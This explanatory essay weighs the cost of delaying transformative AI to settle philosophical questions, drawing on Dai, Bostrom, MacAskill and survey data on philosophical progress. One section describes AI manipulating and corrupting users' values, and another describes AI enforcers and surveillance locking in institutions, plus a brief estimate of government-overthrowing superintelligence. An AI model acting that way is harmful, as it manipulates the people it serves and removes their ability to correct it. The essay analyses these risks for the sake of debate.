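# The opportunity cost of delaying transformative AI to resolve philosophical questions

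## What the proposal to wait is, and what it is compared with

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its extreme form is superintelligence, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes as AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Most arguments about when to build such systems are about whether they will do what their makers want. A smaller group of writers worries that even if the systems do exactly what people want, people might want the wrong things, because nobody has worked out what is valuable, whose interests count or how to reason about such matters. Systems this powerful might then act on those mistakes in ways that later generations could not correct.

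Developers could build transformative AI as soon as they are able to, or they could wait until humanity understands some philosophical questions better. Waiting has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. Here that includes medical cures, wealth, perhaps centuries of extra life for people now living and, on some ethical views, the lives of enormous numbers of people who would otherwise have existed. Whether waiting is worth these losses depends on how bad it would be to get the questions wrong and on whether waiting would prevent that.

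### What people would be waiting to find out

Four questions give a feel for what is at stake.

- **Is it good to create happy lives?** If it is, a civilisation that never leaves Earth wastes nearly everything it could have had, and if it isn't, the empty galaxies are no loss to anyone.
- **Which digital minds matter morally?** A society that wrongly treats conscious software as equipment could run its whole economy on suffering without noticing.
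- **How should one treat tiny chances of vast value?** Someone who simply multiplies probability by payoff should trade a guaranteed paradise for a one-in-a-billion shot at something two billion times better, which strikes many people as mad.
- **How can one tell a good philosophical argument from a merely persuasive one?** The answer decides whether anyone should change their mind when a very eloquent AI urges them to.

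That last question belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how people can do it well. Answering it would help with the other questions on the list, as the computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for years. In the discussion under his post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) listed the two technical approaches he found most promising. One was to solve metaphilosophy well enough that an AI could tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

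A philosophical error here means a mistaken or missing answer to a question of this sort that lowers the value of whatever people build on it. Past societies made many. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold some belief just as bad. Later generations could and did reject Aristotle's view, but under lock-in such correction is no longer possible, because some values, institutions or decisions can't change for a very long time. The case for waiting needs both error and lock-in, since an error that people can fix in fifty years, though harmful, is hardly a reason to delay a technology that might cure cancer.

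### How to count the gains and losses

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, roughly as Bostrom defined it in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). People tend to forget the loss of potential, but it matters more here, because a locked-in philosophical error could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and few people objected.

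How much such a catastrophe matters depends on who counts. On an impersonal view, possible future lives count, whoever would live them. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. In practice, almost everyone in that group is already alive today. Bostrom explained why in a 2003 footnote. Any action with big effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so the alternatives lead to different sets of people, and nobody in either set, except those already conceived, can be better or worse off because of the choice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom accordingly treats the person-affecting perspective as a concern for the interests of existing people.

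A delay would burden people alive now, mostly to protect people who do not yet exist from a philosophical error. Someone with a person-affecting view will therefore find long waits very hard to justify, unless people now alive expect to live long enough to suffer from the error themselves. But whether to hold such a view is roughly the same question as whether creating happy lives is good, which is one of the questions the delay is meant to resolve. Any calculation of how long to wait must therefore assume an answer to that question.

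The relevant risks are of two kinds. Background risk, such as the risk from asteroids or nuclear war, accumulates with each year that humanity spends in its present condition. Transition risk is the one-off risk of introducing transformative AI. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a background risk gives some reason to leave the condition that produces it quickly. A transition risk creates no presumption for or against hurrying, because the total danger need not depend on when the transition starts or how long it takes.

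Suppose, for illustration, that background risk is 0.1% a year and that launching AI today would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of background risk, so it would improve the odds of survival only if it brought the transition risk below roughly 9.1%. That is a small reduction to expect from ten years of safety engineering. Ten years of moral philosophy might not achieve it, since a better theory of population ethics does nothing to stop a machine from disobeying. But philosophy might raise the value of the futures in which humanity survives, which survival odds don't measure.

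Bostrom stresses that building superintelligence and not building it are both risky, and that about 170,000 people die every day in a world without it.

### Three kinds of delay

Writers who favour waiting often mean different things by it, and the opportunity costs differ so much that it helps to name each one.

*Stopping early* means halting development before transformative AI exists. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. They want the ban because of the danger, but someone could also call for it on philosophical grounds. Stopping early gives up everything the technology would have brought, including any help with the philosophical questions.

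*Pausing before deployment* means building the system and then holding it back from wide use. Bostrom splits the launch date into two parts, T = T_agi + T_pause, where T_agi is the time until general-purpose AI of this power is ready to deploy and T_pause is any further wait that people choose. He summarizes the best policy in many cases as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. During the pause, only a few people can study and consult the extremely capable AI. How long one developer can pause depends on its lead time, which is how far the leading developer or country is ahead of the next. The line between having a system and deploying it may be blurry in practice, because Bostrom concedes that there might be a long series of upgrades and new uses rather than a single launch.

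A variant of this idea is to stop at human-level AI. People would use it freely, for research and for philosophy, and would not go on to superintelligence until they understood the philosophical questions better. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay last revised in March 2026, considers this option and argues that the pause has to come before AI starts rapidly improving AI, so anyone who favours it should be laying the groundwork now.

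*Postponing irreversible uses* is by far the mildest form of waiting. Hospitals and factories use transformative AI, and humanity puts off only the steps it could never reverse, such as settling other star systems or adopting a permanent constitution. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, the philosopher Toby Ord gave examples of the questions that such steps raise: how humanity should govern a growing number of planets, whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common once they can redesign their bodies, and whether far-flung civilisations need a constitution to keep them from destroying one another. Cancer patients would lose nothing if these questions stayed open for another three hundred years, because hospitals would already be using the AI.

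One proposal to wait is the long reflection, a period after humanity has made existential risk small in which people work out what is valuable before they act irreversibly. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's book *The Precipice*, which places this period between reaching safety and achieving humanity's potential. For the length of the period, EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, "thousands or millions of years" from Dai and perhaps a million from MacAskill, who in another interview pictured ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. Because civilisation could last for billions of years, MacAskill compares such a wait to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

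Someone can support a long reflection of ten thousand years and still want transformative AI next year, because the reflection would take place after AI arrives. In MacAskill's version, humanity already has vastly more intelligence and technology than today. AI systems do a good deal of the philosophy, putting forward arguments while people keep the final judgement, at least for a long while. This is AI-assisted reflection, meaning inquiry in which AI systems do much or most of the work. In Dai's version, too, humanity stops technological progress some time after AI arrives and before it colonises space.

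Felix Stocker in 2020 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2021 criticized the idea. In the EA Forum's account of their objection, nobody could bring existential risk close to zero without making large, irreversible decisions about global government, space and human enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to precede. This seems a strong objection to a plan to achieve safety first and reflect afterwards. It is weaker against postponing particular steps one at a time, where humanity would accept some lock-in for the sake of safety and refuse the rest.

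### Where the debate came from

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling the nearby galaxies, but concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should still put safety ahead of speed. MacAskill was describing the long reflection in interviews by 2018. In February 2019 Dai argued that a good long-term future requires right answers to many questions that humans find hard, and that something would probably go wrong with each of the five ways he knew of to reach them. Ord's *The Precipice* brought the long reflection to a wider audience in 2020. In 2026 Bostrom counted only the interests of people alive today and found that launching transformative AI fairly early is often best for them, even at a high risk of catastrophe. He left the impersonal analysis for later work, so his two papers conflict less than they appear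 to.

### Why the question is pressing now

If transformative AI were two centuries away, philosophers could do their work without anyone delaying it, but forecasts from late 2026 put it much closer. On November 10 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the most bullish of them had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because METR, an independent evaluation organisation, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI itself responsible for most of the speed-up. On November 13 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in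 every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance above 50%.

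These forecasts are uncertain. Several of the forecasters changed their minds substantially within a few months, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. But the argument about philosophy doesn't depend on precise dates. Erdil's date is only fourteen years away, and Dai, in replies to comments on his 2019 post, thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years. On these forecasts, AI arrives long before the philosophers are done, unless AI helps them or someone delays it. Dai was still working on the problem in 2026, when he discussed with Forethought, in *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI on crucial questions about the long-run future.

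Hardly anyone with influence is asking for a slowdown to resolve philosophical questions. Most current calls for slowing down rest on safety. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is typical. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), speaking as a private citizen, he gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, to the conditions for going ahead, which don't include resolving population ethics.

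*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* is an exception. It favours a pause until people know how to solve both alignment and the problems that would remain afterwards, including the welfare of AI systems and moral error. It argues that companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems. It also expresses doubts about whether a pause is achievable or would help, given how few people care about these problems, but still prefers one because the other options look worse.

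The difference in motive affects how the losses from delay should be counted. If governments stop AI for ten years on safety grounds, the philosophy done in that decade adds no delay. The philosophical argument has to justify only the extra years between when the engineers are satisfied and when the philosophers are. But it has to justify them even though the benefits of going ahead would by then be large and the danger of losing control comparatively small.

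## Philosophical mistakes that advanced AI could make permanent

The case for waiting depends on how much value would be lost if advanced AI made a philosophical error permanent. Wei Dai thinks that the loss could be enormous and that humanity has no reliable way to avoid it.

### Five ways to get the philosophy right

Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists five ways, two of them suggested by other people, to reach the philosophical answers that a good future depends on. All five look difficult to him, and he explains why mostly in replies to readers.

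1. People answer all the important questions in advance and program the answers into the AI. If this takes the century or more that Dai expects, AI is likely to arrive first.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into an AI that then answers the questions by itself. But metaphilosophy is a hard philosophical problem too. In a comment on the EA Forum, Dai wrote that it seems to need a breakthrough so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing on the right way to deliberate.
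3. AI learns to do philosophy from human philosophers, or consults simulated ones. Engineers can test whether an AI's bridge design holds up. Philosophy has no such test, so people might not notice if the AI's reasoning went astray.
4. Humanity agrees to stop technological progress after AI but before space settlement, and holds a long reflection. Rival governments and companies would all have to keep to the agreement, possibly for thousands of years.
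5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they defer to their users and accept correction. Users who care about philosophy rely on their AI to keep them safe, and to secure them a fair share of the universe, until someone finds the answers. Enough users have to care, and nobody's ignorance can be allowed to cause a disaster in the meantime.

One reader objected that when people say there are only so many ways to do something, they usually just lack imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways he and others could think of, and that if people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, the problem probably is difficult. That is a fair inference, but the evidence is weak if few people have tried, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, thought almost no one was working on the problem.

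Only one of the five approaches has to succeed. If each had a 20% chance and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time. Dai's pessimism therefore depends on obstacles that the approaches share. Competition between developers, for example, makes it harder to wait for the answers, agree on a stop, and keep AI systems from manipulating their users.

### How AI could corrupt its users' values

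Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which he thought might "just work". Dai's main worry about it was that AI would corrupt people's values, by accident or on purpose.

AI could do this by accident while trying to help. Machine-learning systems often misbehave in situations unlike their training, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI might give people so much power so quickly, or such strange new choices, that their moral judgements become nearly random. It might invent entertainment far more addictive than social media. If someone asked it for moral advice, it might come up with a wrong argument that hardly anyone can resist.

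People could also use AI to corrupt others' values deliberately. A government could use it to change the values of people in neighbouring countries, and could easily measure success by checking whether they adopted the new values. Defence is harder because nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful information. People could refuse all outside contact, but they would then lose conversations that might improve their views.

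Shah replied that deliberate corruption looks like a problem of incentives, which policy could address. On accidental corruption, Shah said that people who care about philosophy already worry about their values drifting, and could ask a corrigible AI to hold back risky questions until they and the AI had worked out what corrupts values. Dai answered that someone can want to be careful without knowing how. If AI obeys its users, reckless users can harm themselves, and if it obeys the companies that run it, a few people get the kind of power that tends to corrupt. Shah conceded that corrigible AI with good overseers does not clearly solve deliberate corruption. Neither had much evidence about how likely any of this was, so the exchange supports only treating corruption as a serious possibility.

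### How a mistake becomes permanent

Many past regimes and their mistakes ended because rulers died, lost wars or faced revolts. Hitler wanted his Reich to last a thousand years, but it ended after twelve, when Germany lost the Second World War. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as any person could remove these sources of change, allowing an institution to pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

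The founders would first need a complete record of what they want. Written documents leave gaps. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and later generations could ask a stored copy of it about new cases.

The record must also survive. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage at a given point in the data. With three copies, the majority is wrong at that point about once in 3,400 cases, and with five, about once in 100,000. The risk keeps falling exponentially as the institution adds copies, and storing them in many places prevents a local accident from destroying them all.

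The institution also needs enforcers. Human soldiers and officials have their own desires, and they sometimes desert or stage a coup. AI enforcers could share the founders' goals, and the institution could make as many as its hardware allowed. It could watch its subjects closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons, founding a rival institution or escaping into space.

AI systems that keep learning might still change their values. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy for each important decision, or brief several copies differently and let them vote. It could also forbid any reasoning that might lead to a change of values, which would halt philosophy. A philosophical error would then be very hard to correct, because the institution would suppress the research that might reveal it.

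AI systems don't age, and with better medicine the people who control them might not either. How much this matters is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, how long rulers live matters much less than whether their enforcers are loyal.

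All this assumes that engineers have solved alignment and that the institution has the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. Progress on alignment would therefore make this kind of lock-in easier.

A hasty rule for dividing up space could be as permanent as a dictatorship, because the first wave of settlement may claim nearly all the resources that humanity will ever reach.

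### Why a single mistake could cost most of the value

People might lock in an error and still have a wonderful future. In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering. They argue that even this world could miss most of the value humanity could achieve, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

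Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. That coin toss would horrify most people. They admit their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but they think most plausible moral views lead to something like it.

Technology will increase the practical differences between moral theories. Today, someone who values only pleasure and someone who also values knowledge and friendship both want to cure diseases, because healthy people have more of all three. An advanced civilisation could fill the galaxies with minds that feel constant bliss and know nothing. This might be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but it would waste nearly all the value the future could have had if knowledge and friendship matter too.

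Often no choice is safe. A society that gives digital minds no rights might wrong trillions of them. If it gives them the vote, they might soon outvote humans and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

Matthew Adelstein's *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) gives a starker example from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value even if the person is glad to be alive. Adelstein points out that the best world on the total view may be bad on a critical-level view.

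Suppose a civilisation can support either a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each or ten billion lives with a welfare of 50 each. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, so the larger population is worth 1,000 billion and the smaller one 500 billion. A critical-level view with a threshold of 2 subtracts 2 from each life's welfare before adding, so the larger population is worth minus 1,000 billion and the smaller one 480 billion. If this critical-level view is correct, a civilisation that locked in the total view would have created a world worse than an empty universe.

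Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If each of five factors is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. One very low factor can remove most of the future's value. In one of their examples, six factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is 0.03.

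The model's most important feature, that the factors multiply, is an assumption. If they added up instead, that same future would keep 78% of the value. The factors also may not be independent, since a society wise enough to get one question right will probably do better on the others. The model shows how a nearly perfect future could be nearly worthless compared with the best one, but whether value works this way is itself a question for moral philosophy.

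The phrase "worthless by comparison" can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value would be barren or hollow. Even today's world without any of its harm and pain might have only a tiny fraction of the value that a great future could have.

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai suggests that our universe may be a simulation running inside much larger and richer ones. If so, our descendants might escape into a larger universe or influence what happens there, and the value at stake could far exceed anything in the galaxies around us. A civilisation could lose that value by never noticing the possibility, miscalculating the odds or misjudging the worth of alien forms of life, and no experiment would reveal the mistake.

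Dai's argument resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomical reward that is almost certainly imaginary. Dai isn't sure whether his argument has the same flaw. He says he is only asking people to get into a position where they can work out what to do. He also grants that influencing larger universes may prove impossible or not worthwhile, in which case humanity would lose nothing by ignoring them. Readers who distrust tiny chances of vast value can drop this part of the case, because the losses within our own universe would be large enough to support it.

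### Estimating the loss

The expected loss is the product of three factors:

Expected loss = chance of lock-in × chance of a serious error, given lock-in × share of value lost to the error

If the chance of lock-in is 0.5, the chance of serious error is 0.75 and the share of value lost is 0.8, the expected loss is 30% of the value the future would have had if people had got the philosophy right. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

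Past moral blind spots, such as Aristotle's, are some evidence that the chance of error is high. Adelstein remarks that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have brought slavery with them, and if they had done so sixty years ago, they might have brought segregation.

A delay would recover only part of the 30% expected loss. Suppose ten more years of philosophy cut the chance of serious error from 75% to 65%. The expected loss would fall to 26%, saving 4% of the future's value. On an impersonal view, that could be worth more than everything humanity has achieved so far, but on a person-affecting view it might be worth very little.

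### Whether roughly right answers are enough

William_S, a reader who replied to Dai in 2019, suggested that resolving the philosophical questions well enough for "a pretty good future" might be fairly easy, even if resolving them fully, so as to reach the best possible future, might be very hard or impossible. Another reader compared the situation to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, which makes extremely precise predictions although, by that reader's account, its mathematics is still inconsistent. Perhaps people can likewise build good institutions based on unfinished philosophy.

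Dai agreed that there was a significant chance of getting lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on it. William_S eventually accepted a weaker version of the argument, that humanity should put more effort into philosophy because it might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but not the claim that a pretty good future is doomed without enormous progress. The weaker version is a good reason to pay more philosophers, but it does much less to justify stopping AI.

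The expected loss depends on what counts as a serious error. Someone who would be content with a common-sense utopia can tolerate many mistakes and might put the chance of a serious one at 0.25, which lowers the expected loss to 0.10. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy people make a future twice as good would consider it a catastrophic mistake for a society to settle for one solar system.

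### Whether trade could recover the value

People who disagree about values can still make deals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical dispute between deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight for control, each side has an expected value of 50. If the welfarists instead reduce suffering using the methods that disturb nature least, each side gets 60 for certain.

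Advanced technology might allow far bigger bargains between people with different moral views. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority turning the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leaving the other reachable galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. A good future wouldn't require everyone to accept the correct moral view, so long as some people did and had something to trade.

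Such deals work best when the parties want different things. If two groups both want as many resources as possible, and each would use them in a way the other considers worthless, neither can gain much from a trade. Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources, so the people with the best values might be the easiest to extort. And if only a few people hold power, the correct view may not be represented among them.

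MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The case for trade and compromise raised his estimate to close to 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. That is still a loss of at least 90%, or three times the loss in the worked example.

But philosophical error doesn't explain all of that loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will act on the right moral view even with superintelligent advisers. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing. More philosophy might teach people what is good without making them want it, in which case part of the loss would remain however long they waited.

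If trade halved the share of value lost, from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected loss in the example would fall from 0.30 to 0.15.

### Whether lock-in will happen

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in is feasible. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution they couldn't change later, and they expect disagreement among the great powers to be a much bigger obstacle than cost.

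On the other hand, if the world had even a 0.1% chance each year of falling into some permanent arrangement, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. This is a reason to expect lock-in eventually, but a poor reason to delay AI now, because people would have plenty of time to work on philosophy before a lock-in that was centuries away. The case for delay depends on a substantial chance of lock-in soon after AI arrives.

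There is some reason to expect this permanence early. AI may speed up technological and political change so much that leaders who only want to keep power and stay safe for the rest of their lives have to make their institutions far more stable than today's. Once they have set up the necessary surveillance and international agreements, it might take little more effort to make the arrangement last for many centuries. This is plausible, but it rests on several guesses about what leaders will want and whether they can agree.

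If the chance of early lock-in is 0.1, the expected loss in the example is 0.06. If the other two replies are also right, so that the chance of serious error is 0.25 and the share lost is 0.4, the expected loss drops to 0.01. Reasonable people could defend either 0.30 or 0.01, and a delay that looks clearly worthwhile at 0.30 may look absurd at 0.01.

### Whether the problem is too broad to justify a pause

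Another EA Forum user describes an AI pause as Dai's "plan A". In a 2026 online discussion, one commenter agreed that some work on metaphilosophy is worthwhile but complained that Dai defines the problem much too broadly. The commenter argued that people who demand solutions to every philosophical problem, or perfect certainty about what is valuable, may never get them. They could then use the lack of solutions to justify policies with large downsides, such as pauses, without having shown why the problem is so important. The commenter thought a mixture of philosophy, politics and moral trade could secure 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it.

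Another participant replied that if people narrow the problem too early, they will fall back on the ways of thinking they were hoping to check. This participant wanted at least one person working full time on the possibility that current plans are badly mistaken.

The commenter gave no basis for the 80–90% figure, which is far more optimistic than MacAskill's 5–10%. But the complaint about breadth seems right when applied to pauses. Employing a few researchers on a vaguely defined problem costs little, and they may well find a better definition. Halting a technology that could save millions of lives is a much greater sacrifice, so anyone who wants to do that on Dai's grounds should be able to say which questions need answers first, and why people would probably answer them better after waiting.

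## Whether people make philosophical progress when given more time

In the earlier example, ten more years of philosophy cut the chance of serious error from 75% to 65%, or one percentage point a year. Nobody has shown that people can make progress that fast on their own, and most of the evidence suggests they are much slower.

A delay reduces error only if someone works on the right questions, their work moves towards the truth, other people recognise that progress, and those in power act on it. If each of these four steps had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%.

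### Who would do the work

David Bourget and David Chalmers listed 7,685 philosophers for their 2020 survey of the profession, covering university departments in six English-speaking countries and people elsewhere who publish in English. Very few of them seem to study the questions that might justify a delay. Dai published a list of philosophical problems in AI alignment in 2019. Six years later, a few philosophers had told him they found it helpful, but he knew of no concrete work that had come of it. Amanda Askell was the only professional philosopher he could name who worked closely with alignment researchers.

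That is one outsider's impression, but if it is roughly right, the field has a lot of room to grow. If 1% of the people on Bourget and Chalmers's list switched to these problems, 77 more philosophers would be working on them. But a pause wouldn't make them switch. They could have done so at any time since 2019, and a ban on advanced AI might make the questions seem less urgent.

### What philosophers believe and how much it changes

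Bourget and Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey in 2009 and again in 2020. In 2009 they sent thirty multiple-choice questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and about 47% replied. In 2020 they wrote to everyone on a longer list of philosophers, and 1,785 people, or 23%, answered at least fifty of a hundred questions. Five of those questions bear on what people should do with advanced AI.

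| Question | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Are there moral truths? | Moral realism 62%, moral anti-realism 26% |
| May people eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk 27%, neither 18% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, pleasant experience 13% |
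| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. Respondents could endorse several answers or none, so the shares don't add up to 100%. None of the hundred questions was about population ethics, so the survey provides no direct evidence about the subject that the value of a large future depends on most.

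Overall, the answers of people who took part both times barely changed in eleven years. Support for moral realism rose from 54.9% to 56.4%, and support for anti-realism fell from 30.6% to 27.6%. Support for consequentialism fell more, from 29.4% to 23.7%. These are net figures, so if ten people became realists while ten others gave realism up, the totals would stay the same. The figures therefore don't measure how often individual philosophers changed their minds, but the group's overall shift is what matters for a delay.

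The biggest shift was on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The share of these repeat respondents who would divert it fell from 74.8% in 2009 to 67.4% in 2020. This may not reflect a change of mind, because in 2020 Bourget and Chalmers added a second case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Among respondents who took a side, 89.2% would divert the trolley if they saw the trolley question first, but only 77.5% would if they had just read about the footbridge. The 2009 survey had no footbridge question, so this order effect, which seems at least as large as the drop, could explain much of it.

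### Why agreement is a poor measure of progress

Philosophers might agree on something false. Willard Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. According to Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Quine's power in the profession helped make the distinction unpopular for decades. It has since recovered, and 62.5% of the 2020 respondents accepted it, so at least one of the two majorities, the earlier one against it or the later one for it, was wrong.

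Progress can also reduce agreement. If everyone is confident that animals don't matter and then half of them start to doubt it, a survey will show more disagreement, even though people may be closer to the truth.

The survey's questions and answer options also make progress harder to measure. A survey about the big open questions leaves out whatever philosophers have already settled. Physics, psychology and linguistics grew out of philosophy, and their successes now count as science. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers also accept a common complaint that their answer options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Someone with a better answer than any listed would have looked like one more dissenter.

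The surveys are still useful because if philosophers were rapidly finding the truth about ethics and could show one another that they had, some of that progress should have appeared in eleven years of answers.

### Three views of the record

In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, Eric Dietrich (2011) argues that philosophy hasn't advanced in three thousand years. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints in the physics and biology lectures but raises his hand in the metaphysics class and corrects the professor. Because Dietrich invented the scene, it illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. Aristotle might have found the class harder once the professor started using modern logic.

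Chalmers thinks that philosophy makes progress, but much less than the hard sciences, by which he means mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He compares the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. By the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

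Chalmers attributes the lack of agreement among philosophers to the premises of their arguments. A mathematician who rejects a proof has to reject an axiom or a step that everyone else accepts, which is very hard to defend, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually deny some premise without giving up much. The argument then leads to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side replaces the crude version of its view with a cleverer one.

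Chalmers thinks philosophers do better at showing that specific theories are false. One of his examples is the large agreement that knowledge is not just justified true belief. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right. They have a true belief about the time and a decent reason for it, but they don't seem to know the time. Yet in 2020, 24% of the respondents who answered the question still accepted the theory or leaned towards it. If about a quarter of them weren't persuaded by one of the most famous refutations in philosophy, it's hard to be confident that a new refutation in population ethics would persuade a government.

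The optimist is Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* (2017). He argues that philosophers have solved many old problems and failed to notice because they keep giving new problems the old names. His best-known example is the mind-body problem, which in Descartes's version involves three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Every truth is about extension in space or follows from truths about extension.
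2. Truths about thought are not about extension and do not follow from truths about it.
3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes took matter to be nothing more than extension, so he concluded that thought was something over and above matter. Later philosophers and scientists decided that matter is whatever *fills* space, and nobody completely understands what that is. Thought might therefore come from matter even if it can't come from mere extension, so Descartes's argument for a separate mind fails. Stoljar concludes that the problem Descartes posed is solved.

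One objection is that people still argue about how matter could produce consciousness. Stoljar replies that this is a new problem on the same topic. Historians who explain one war by an earlier war can still ask what caused the earlier one, and nobody takes that to mean they have learned nothing. Peter Slezak disagrees in his reply, *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* (2018), arguing that controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century.

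Stoljar seems right that Descartes's famous argument fails because of a mistake about matter, but that doesn't tell a government deciding how to treat digital minds whether they feel anything. In a 2020 survey, 33% of the philosophers who answered favoured functionalism, on which the right kind of software could be conscious, 22% favoured dualism and 13% favoured the view that mental states are brain states. Nearly four centuries after Descartes's *Meditations*, philosophers have clarified the question but still disagree about the answer.

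Negative results might still be enough to prevent some disasters. To stop a civilisation from filling the galaxies with the wrong kind of life, philosophers may only have to show that its plan is bad, without finding the best alternative. This is probably the most promising way for a fairly short delay to help, but it requires the plan's supporters to accept the objection instead of revising the plan slightly and carrying on.

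### What the end of slavery shows

People who believe in moral progress usually point to the abolition of slavery. Dietrich agrees that society improved but gives philosophers almost no credit. In his account, activists and political leaders changed people's attitudes, and philosophers had to catch up. He allows a few exceptions in other areas, such as John Stuart Mill on women's rights.

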